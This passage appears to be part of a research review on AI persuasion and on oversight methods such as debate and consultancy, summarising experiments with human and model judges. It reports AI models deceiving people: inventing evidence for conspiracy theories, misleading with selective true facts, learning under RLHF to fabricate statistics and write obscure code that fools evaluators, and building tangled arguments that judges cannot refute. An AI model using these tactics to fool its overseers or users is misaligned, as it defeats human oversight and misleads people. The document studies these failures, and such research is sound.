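Campaigns have also tried AI conversations. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate and text with thousands of voters at once. It also quotes skeptics in the industry who find political texts annoying with or without AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns use such bots partly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

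Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters texted, that would be 1,700 replies and at most 340 long conversations. If each of those 340 people moved ten points, as in the experiments, the average across all 100,000 would rise by about 0.03 points. No poll could detect a change that small, so the laboratory result could be correct and still have no detectable effect on an election.

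Getting people's attention is therefore the main obstacle, as Simon (2026) also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is far smaller than one might expect, given that chatbots cost almost nothing to run.

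AI does seem to persuade people outside the laboratory when they have chosen to listen. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on ChangeMyView, a forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In a separate OpenAI evaluation, paid raters who judged only the quality of GPT-4o's arguments had put the model at about the 78th percentile. Lying may account for some of the difference, since the Zurich posts included invented personal histories, such as that of a trauma counselor.

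Judges in an oversight protocol are more like those forum users than like voters who ignore a text message. Their job is to read the AI's argument, so they get little protection from the inattention that limits AI's influence in elections.

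## Can people tell true information from false when both feel informative?

The political experiments show how far an AI can move people, but not whether it moves them toward the truth, because most policy questions have no settled correct answer. Conspiracy theories are easier to judge true or false. Costello and colleagues used a language model with web search to check the theories their participants had named, and it rated 91% of them false and only 2% true. An AI is therefore nearly always right when it argues against one of these theories and wrong when it argues for one.

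Their four experiments, with 3,996 Americans in total, compared the two. Each participant described a theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who gave it between a 25% and a 75% chance of being true. They then randomly assigned the AI to promote or debunk the theory. They chose undecided people because, if the AI had debunked theories to believers and promoted them to skeptics, any difference could have come from the people rather than the arguments.

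### When the AI was free to lie

The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. A second model checked its claims against the web and scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy.

| | AI promoting the theory | AI debunking the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change toward the AI's side | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
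| Average accuracy of claims | 65 | 77 |
| Clearly false claims (accuracy under 40) | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Argument strength (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The 1.5-point gap in belief change could easily be due to chance, but the gaps in the ratings are too large for that. The promoting AI's claims were more than twice as likely to be clearly false, yet people said it gave them more new information and argued better. They also rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to the promoting AI.

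Both ratings were higher for the false side, so their truth-tracking is negative, at about −1.0 for new information and −0.3 for argument strength. If you took one person from each group and guessed that whoever reported more new information had heard the false side, you would be right about 60% of the time.

According to one sentence in the paper, the pooled ratings favored the debunking AI by 0.23 standard deviations. This contradicts the separate ratings from the first two experiments and the paper's abstract, so the sentence probably has the direction reversed.

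### Safeguards and an instruction to be accurate

The second experiment repeated the first with the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and it changed people's beliefs about as much as the unrestricted version had. One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior. After GPT-4o agreed and supplied made-up evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

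In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues also told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Clearly false claims by the promoting AI fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The instruction could only work because GPT-4o could already largely tell which of its claims were false.

The table below splits the results into the persuasion part (movement toward the AI's side) and the truth part (movement toward the truth). It treats every theory as false, which slightly oversimplifies them.

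| Version of GPT-4o | Change when debunking | Change when promoting | Persuasion part | Truth part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | 12.9 | −0.8 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

With the unrestricted model, people's beliefs changed a lot but on average got no closer to the truth. The estimate of −0.8 has an uncertainty range of about −2.0 to 0.5, so it doesn't show that they got further from the truth either. Some of the persuasion may also have been reasonable, since participants didn't know the AI's side had been chosen at random.

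The accuracy instruction reduced the debunking AI's effect only a little, but it cut the promoting AI's effect by more than half. Part of that drop came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, its first reply did not try to. When the researchers read 60 of these conversations, they found that the model often began by advocating the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

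For the overall average to be about 4.6, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%. The promoting effect fell by about 7 points compared with the standard model, so weaker arguments account for roughly 4 of those points and refusals for the other 3. The model may also have refused mainly when a theory was hard to defend. To allow for this, the researchers compared only the topics on which it would argue both sides, and debunking still had an effect about 3 points larger than promoting.

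The newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, even though its instructions permitted lying. That protects its users, but it doesn't mean they have become better at spotting falsehoods. A developer can teach a model to recognize well-known conspiracy theories, but it is harder to teach it to refuse when the falsehood is an obscure claim about a company's accounts or a bug in its own code. A supervisor would depend most on the model's honesty in such cases.

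### Misleading people with true statements

Even when instructed to be accurate, the promoting AI raised belief in theories that were almost all false, though few of its claims were clearly false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an AI casting doubt on the Moon landings could point out that NASA appears to have erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, but leave out that good copies of the television broadcast survive.

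In each experiment, the researchers also looked at the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. This comparison is weaker than the main results because nobody assigned conversations to be accurate. Theories with more true facts that seem to support them may be both easier to defend honestly and easier to believe.

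Paltering is a problem for any safeguard that checks claims one at a time. A fact-checker would have to approve the sentence about the erased tapes. To object, it would need to notice what the sentence left out and judge whether the missing information would have changed the listener's mind, which takes nearly as much knowledge as settling the question.

### Corrections and what people share

After talking to a promoting AI, people read that some of its statements were false. They then talked to a second AI, which had the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. The belief of the participant with the chemtrail theory fell from 99% to 10%.

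That is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, and the second AI knew exactly what the first had said. People who had just read that an AI misled them may also have felt they should report less belief. They still didn't end up as skeptical as those who had talked only to a debunking AI, whose belief fell by 12.1 points. A correction may not fully make up for having heard the false case first, though this isn't a clean test because the two conversations had different instructions.

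Costello and colleagues also tested what participants would tell others by asking them to write mock social media posts. Debunking a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, while promoting one had little effect on them. Promotion may have had little effect because a wrong post can embarrass its author. Someone who has gone from 55% to 69% sure of a conspiracy theory may still not want to endorse it publicly. But the posts were only an exercise, and people may be less careful in a private message to a friend.

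### Why can a falsehood feel more informative?

Costello and colleagues suggest that arguments for a conspiracy theory may seem more informative because they violate expectations. Someone who has wondered about chemtrails has probably already heard that the trails are condensation, so an AI debunking the theory often has to repeat a familiar explanation. An AI arguing for the theory can always offer something new if it is free to make up evidence, such as a leaked memo.

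The question was only about information people "had not heard before", so they could correctly give an invented memo a high score. In Hackenburg's political conversations, too, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

Agreement may also have helped the promoting AI. Participants chose theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgment while the promoting AI could affirm it. That would explain why the promoting AI seemed more collaborative, and people may rate arguments higher when they come from a partner they enjoy talking to. But agreement is probably not the whole explanation, because participants were undecided, with an average belief of about 55, and the debunking AI was also agreeing with doubts they already had.

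Neither explanation requires the AI to lie. An obscure fact can be as new to people as an invented one, and in the third experiment, where the two AIs' claims were almost equally accurate, people still rated the promoting AI slightly higher for new information and collaboration.

Researchers could separate novelty from falsehood by having an AI defend surprising truths and familiar falsehoods. If novelty drives the ratings, the surprising truths should score higher. Researchers can't run this test with conspiracy theories because the false side is nearly always less familiar.

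### Honest and deceptive advice in a quiz

Survey participants lose nothing by wrongly believing a conspiracy theory, so they may not have tried very hard to get it right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Each question had two options, and the topics included trivia, optical illusions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and changed some of the topics.

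| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct after honest advice | Correct after deceptive advice | Average with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

The last column gives equal weight to honest and deceptive advice. If people could tell the two apart, they would follow the honest advice, ignore the deceptive advice, and score higher than people who worked alone. Instead, they scored exactly the same with a human persuader as they would have without one, and slightly lower with either AI. Claude's greater skill widened the gap between scores with its honest and deceptive advice but did not raise the average.

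These averages understate how well people resisted deception. Working alone, people got about 70% of the answers right, so deceptive advice had more answers to spoil than honest advice had to correct. Honest advice from Claude corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong, while its deceptive advice spoiled only about 22% of those they would have got right. Liu and colleagues recommend using questions that people answer correctly about half the time, which would make the two effects easier to compare. Even then, people are usually surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, so their confidence may protect them, rather than an ability to tell true information from false.

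As the quiz went on, people also followed Claude's wrong suggestions less often, by about 1.6 percentage points with each question and about 14 points by the tenth, but they followed its correct suggestions about as often as before. People who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference. The people who resisted Claude may have been more skeptical or better informed from the start, but the steady decline in following wrong suggestions suggests that at least some of them learned from noticing that Claude was wrong.

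That defense requires a judge who knows enough to notice when the AI says something false. A supervisor of a more capable AI may never get that first warning.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a feature of the messages that could explain Claude's lead over human persuaders. The best candidate was its use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which predicted success even after they accounted for length. But they did not assign those words at random, and in Wu's experiment an emphatic tone was less persuasive than a plain one. The words may be correlated with something else about how Claude writes.

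### How much of an advantage does the truth have?

The best evidence for a truth advantage in the conspiracy experiments comes from the people whose beliefs changed most. In the first experiment, 16% of those who talked to the debunking AI moved at least 40 points toward its position, compared with 7% of those who talked to the promoting AI. Perhaps invented evidence can make a theory seem more plausible, but only a real explanation can fully convince people.

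The scale may explain some of this difference. Belief can rise by 40 points only if it starts at 60 or below, and fall by 40 only if it starts at 40 or above. Participants' starting belief averaged about 55, so more of them probably had room for a large fall than a large rise.

The choice of questions can make false answers look more persuasive than true ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI's answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers but only 67.2% of its correct ones. The experimenters had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, where the wrong answer sounds right, and they warn against generalizing from the result. Researchers who wanted to show that true answers are more persuasive could do so by picking easy questions.

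*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that misleading AI explanations raised people's belief in false news headlines and lowered their belief in true ones. People were 14 percentage points less accurate with these explanations than with none. The deceptive explanations were also more convincing than the honest ones, possibly because an AI that may say anything has more arguments to choose from.

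People therefore don't seem to favor true information over false by default when one AI does all the talking. They did better when the AI had to keep to accurate claims, or when they already knew something about the subject. None of these experiments had anyone argue for the other side, which would be another way to help.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

An AI can also seem more reliable than it is without any intent to deceive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and an AI's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

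Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often a person was more confident in the right one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, a difference that could be due to chance.

The models' internal probabilities identified the right answer in about 75% to 78% of such pairs, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so in about 60%, so the explanations left out useful information. Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its probability was low. People judged the AI's answers more accurately in these cases, but their own answers didn't improve. They could tell that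 the AI was probably wrong but didn't know enough to find the right option.

The models in that experiment are old, but later work with different tasks has found the same gap. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Confidence may rise even without an explanation, since *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people became more confident after just seeing an AI's answer.

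Giving people source material doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using AI explanations, retrieved passages or both. Their confidence averaged above 60% even on the claims they got wrong, and the passages made them more confident than the explanations did, whether they were right or wrong.

### Training an AI on approval

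If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, a model trained on their approval may start to produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both models with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and asked people to judge their work before and after.

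The reading questions had two rewards. One came from a model that predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from a model that predicted which chatbot answers people prefer in general. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Judgments that were wrong |
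|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Evaluators chose between two answers to each reading question, so random guessing would have produced a 50% error rate, lower than their 58.5%.

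The models learned to mislead evaluators without being told to, which is a clear case of reward hacking. After training, the reading model made up statistics that evaluators found authoritative, picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often, but researchers can only use this reward when they already know the correct answers.

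Time pressure probably made the problem worse. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's account of it. People with more time would have caught more of the invented quotations, but professional raters of chatbot answers are often rushed too.

### Do model judges fall for plausible explanations?

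*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images and text. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The images included medical scans and charts, and the model could check the answer by looking at them.

The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only the explanation beside it. They showed the answer either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation written by GPT-5.4 mini: a plain justification, a step-by-step chain of reasoning, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as threats. The table gives the average share of answers the judges accepted.

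| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | 19.1 points |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% | 17.1 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% | 16.9 points |
| Deliberate persuasion | 70.1% | 87.4% | 17.3 points |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Threats, which other models rated the most rhetorical technique, worked about as well as packing in information, which they rated the least rhetorical. Across all 41 techniques, how rhetorical a technique was had no relation to how many more wrong answers the judges accepted.

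Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure separately how well the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accepted any answer. The judges became more willing to accept answers, but their ability to distinguish right ones from wrong ones did not clearly change. The people who read Steyvers's longer explanations showed a similar pattern.

The judges responded to what the explanations said, not just to their presence. Generic text made them slightly less likely to accept an answer, and an explanation of a different question made them much less likely to. An explanation that supported the answer often overrode a firm judgment. When given a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

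Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they had an explanation, although Luna accepted more wrong answers with explanations on a separate set of images. Telling the judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem themselves first, helped some models but not others.

A developer could easily miss this failure. The judges accepted more of the correct answers as well as more of the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, even became more accurate overall while accepting 8 to 10 more wrong answers in every hundred.

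## Does rewarding the debater who wins lead judges to the truth?

Cai's judges accepted wrong answers that nobody had argued against. Debate adds an opponent who gains by arguing against them. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AIs take turns making short statements. Each AI chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a false one, and both may choose the same answer.

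The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, an AI wins most often by telling the truth, and a developer can reward the winner without knowing the right answer.

### How a short debate could settle a hard question

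Suppose a traveler asks where to go on vacation. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveler might have forgotten about the passport and never heard of the faster service, but she doesn't need to think of either herself, because each AI has a reason to raise points that weaken the other's case.

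The AIs follow a single line of argument to the point that decides the answer, without listing everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other in a discussion. The judge of an ideal debate could therefore reach the right verdict while learning very little about either place.

A mathematical example shows how much work debate can save a judge. An AI states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge can't count. It then has to give a separate count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks a wrong half to split next. After about 30 splits only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

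Irving and colleagues generalize this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge limited to quick calculations can settle the problems in a class called NP by checking one AI's answer and its supporting evidence. With two perfect debaters, she can settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that covers everything a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is far larger than NP. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI has.

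The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment in which two programs saw a handwritten digit, made conflicting claims about which digit it was, and took turns revealing pixels to a third program that acted as judge. Shown six pixels at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false answer in advance.

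### What the judge has to be able to do

The judge can rely on the opponent to point out a lie, but she has to recognize it as one and let that one point decide the debate. Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater makes a moving argument and a weaker one, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

Another worry is that people believe what they want to hear. If an AI opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts, its opponent may find it hard to correct, because the reply may depend on premises she rejects. Many real questions also depend on a lot of weak evidence rather than a single decisive point. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, but they aren't sure this works in general.

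Their sample instruction is for the judge to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". That is close to asking which AI was more informative, except that false information shouldn't count. In consultancy, the judge would have to notice on her own if the AI invented a statistic. In debate, the opponent can point it out, and she only has to decide who is right.

An opponent can also counter true but misleading statements. In the example of the erased moonwalk tapes, an opponent would point out that good copies of the broadcast survive. And if a capable opponent has every reason to attack a claim but doesn't, the judge has some evidence that the claim is sound. A consultant has no opponent, so its claims get no such support.

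However, a false objection that the judge believes helps the opponent just as much as a true one. The judge therefore has to evaluate the dispute about the claim instead of the claim itself, so debate helps only if the dispute is easier to judge.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Barnes and Christiano tried the game with human debaters and judges on physics questions. In *Debate update*, they report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. This is usually called the obfuscated arguments problem.

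Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it, though a standard test shows that it has factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this with two claims, that there is no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that the standard test is much easier to verify. In their physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike.

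They also describe a general strategy for the dishonest debater, who picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on. The result is a large structure of plausible claims, some of them false, and even the debater doesn't know which.

Suppose the finished argument has 100 steps and one hidden error. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because true answers sometimes need them. If she is 99% sure of each step in a sound 100-step argument, and treats the steps as independent, she should be only 37% sure of the conclusion. A dishonest opponent could then win by saying there must be a mistake somewhere.

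Judges would probably also rate a tangled argument as highly informative, since almost every step is a substantive and correct claim. The opponent can't help the judge find the false claim, because the opponent doesn't know which one it is either.

Barnes and Christiano fixed some other problems. Their early rules made a debater pick one of the opponent's claims to dispute, so the debater couldn't effectively challenge a set of true claims with a misleading implication. They added the option of disputing whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. But they had no fix for tangled arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions prover-estimator debate, a protocol that theorists proposed in 2025 to reduce the risk. That work is mathematical, so it doesn't show how often real models would run into the problem or exploit it.

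### Debaters who had read the story

Carro and colleagues cite two early text experiments, both from 2022, in which short debates failed to make people more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using longer debates and skilled debaters, many from New York University's debate team.

The debaters read a science fiction story that the judge couldn't see. They then argued over a hard question about it, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. In consultancy, a single expert defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice the space per turn. The researchers ran both formats with people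 and with GPT-4 as the experts, always with human judges.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | New quoted characters per round | Information gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.09 bits |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.01 bits |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.00 bits |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.01 bits |

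The last column measures movement toward the right answer, so a judge whose confidence in that answer drops from 50% to 25% loses one bit. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet their judges moved almost no closer to the right answer on average. The quotes were real, but dishonest consultants chose theirs to support the wrong answer.

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the judges' mistakes, about 25 in each format. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent could quote that evidence. The most common problem in debate, found in 46% of mistakes, was that the honest debater hadn't used the available evidence well.

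Consultancy judges were also too confident. They picked the right answer 74% of the time, but the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so they scored worse than if they had answered 50% at the start and stopped.

Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. It repeated quotes it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%). The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the people and conditions weren't fully matched because the team added consultancy partway through.

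### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

AI debaters did help when the models were better and the limits on length were stricter. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and gave each side three turns. The table shows how often judges who hadn't read the story chose the right answer.

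| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also tested how making the speakers more persuasive affected judges' accuracy. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't see the story and wasn't told the right answer, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. The model judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants did.

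Simple arithmetic explains much of the contrast. Let *a* be how often the judge accepts a consultant's answer when it is right, and *b* how often she accepts it when it is wrong. If half the answers are right:

accuracy in consultancy = (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2

A consultant who always wins has *a* = *b* = 1, which leaves the judge at 50% accuracy. In a debate between two copies of the same model, one copy has to lose, so extra skill can't raise both sides' success rates. The judge also hears both answers defended, so her general readiness to believe what she hears, which produced the persuasion part in the earlier calculations, mostly cancels out. Accuracy then depends on whether the extra skill helps the true side more than the false one.

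Rewarding the winning debater led judges toward the truth in these experiments, but it may not elsewhere. If false claims seem more novel, as they did in Costello's conversations about conspiracy theories, adding an opponent doesn't automatically cancel that advantage. Khan's debaters also had a tool that showed the judge which quotations were genuine. This favors the honest side, which usually has better passages to quote when the question is about a story. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also much weaker pressure than training a model to win.

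Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, later tested tasks such as mathematics and coding, where no text is hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate on these tasks gave little benefit over having the judge answer alone, and it could hurt when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. The gains in Khan's study may therefore owe a lot to debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't see, rather than to better checking of arguments.

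### People who changed their minds in the right direction

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without hiding any text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific developments that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The counts below come from the published percentages.

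| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The consultant got 43% of its judges to switch verdicts, compared with 25% in debate, and raised their confidence more. But its judges moved away from the truth about as often as toward it, so someone who measured only changed verdicts or confidence would have preferred the worse protocol.

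In the debate group, 19 of the 23 people who switched answers moved toward the truth. The group's low starting accuracy can't easily explain this. More than half the group had a wrong answer to correct, but if the 23 had been a random sample of the group, only 13 or 14 would have moved toward the truth. Still, the group's final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

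Results from two other groups in the experiment strengthen the case. These groups also read a debate and answered alone, before discussing it with other people or with AIs. One group rose from 52% right to 63% and the other from 50% to 54%, though neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests. Together, the 324 people in all three groups went from 48% right to 59%, so about four in ten were still wrong after reading the debate. The combined gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the headline 16.

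Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 74% of those who were at least 75% confident were right. Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and gave more weight to the confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate did not add to accuracy.

### Did the lesson transfer?

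Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit transfers to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on questions asked before the debate and 58.4% on those asked after it.

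The test of whether 58.4% beats guessing gave p = 1.0, so it provides no evidence of a benefit. The researchers instead note that these people did about as well as those who answered the question they had read about. But both groups were small, and the uncertainty on that comparison runs from roughly 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is compatible with complete transfer and with none.

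The p-value of 1.0 also makes the result look worse than it is, because it includes a correction for running many tests. Without the correction, 52 right answers out of 89 would give a p-value of about 0.14. Transfer is plausible, since the debaters had to argue in line with a general position on a question such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. A reader who changed her mind about that could work out the other answers. Showing transfer would take more people, and questions of equal difficulty before and after.

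### Model judges were a mixed group

Carro's results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Claude's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates.

The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had almost no effect for GPT-5.2 or Claude. These judges may have been following the instruction to hold a belief rather than weighing the arguments, which makes the result hard to compare with the result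 for people.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

Training a model with debate requires a judge whose verdicts are accurate enough to use as rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests the judge's accuracy without training a model. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model, the judge, labeled the solution right or wrong. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend something it thought was false.

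The researchers scored the labels with macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
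| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairings that improved, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more valuable kind of improvement because, in training, a wrong approval teaches the model that a flawed answer is good. A second consultant didn't help in the same way on the programming problems, since it added more advocacy but nobody checked the solution.

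In both pairings that didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge often stopped checking for itself once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of those from consultancy but 31% of those from debate, where it otherwise mostly summarized the two sides' arguments. A critic can thus lead a judge to check less, which is harmless only if the critic is reliable.

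With only five pairings, the explanation could still be wrong. The three pairings that gained also had the most capable models, and any of several abilities might have made the difference. In all three, the critic's opening statement provided almost the whole benefit. Judges who saw further rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

### When a little checking makes the judge worse

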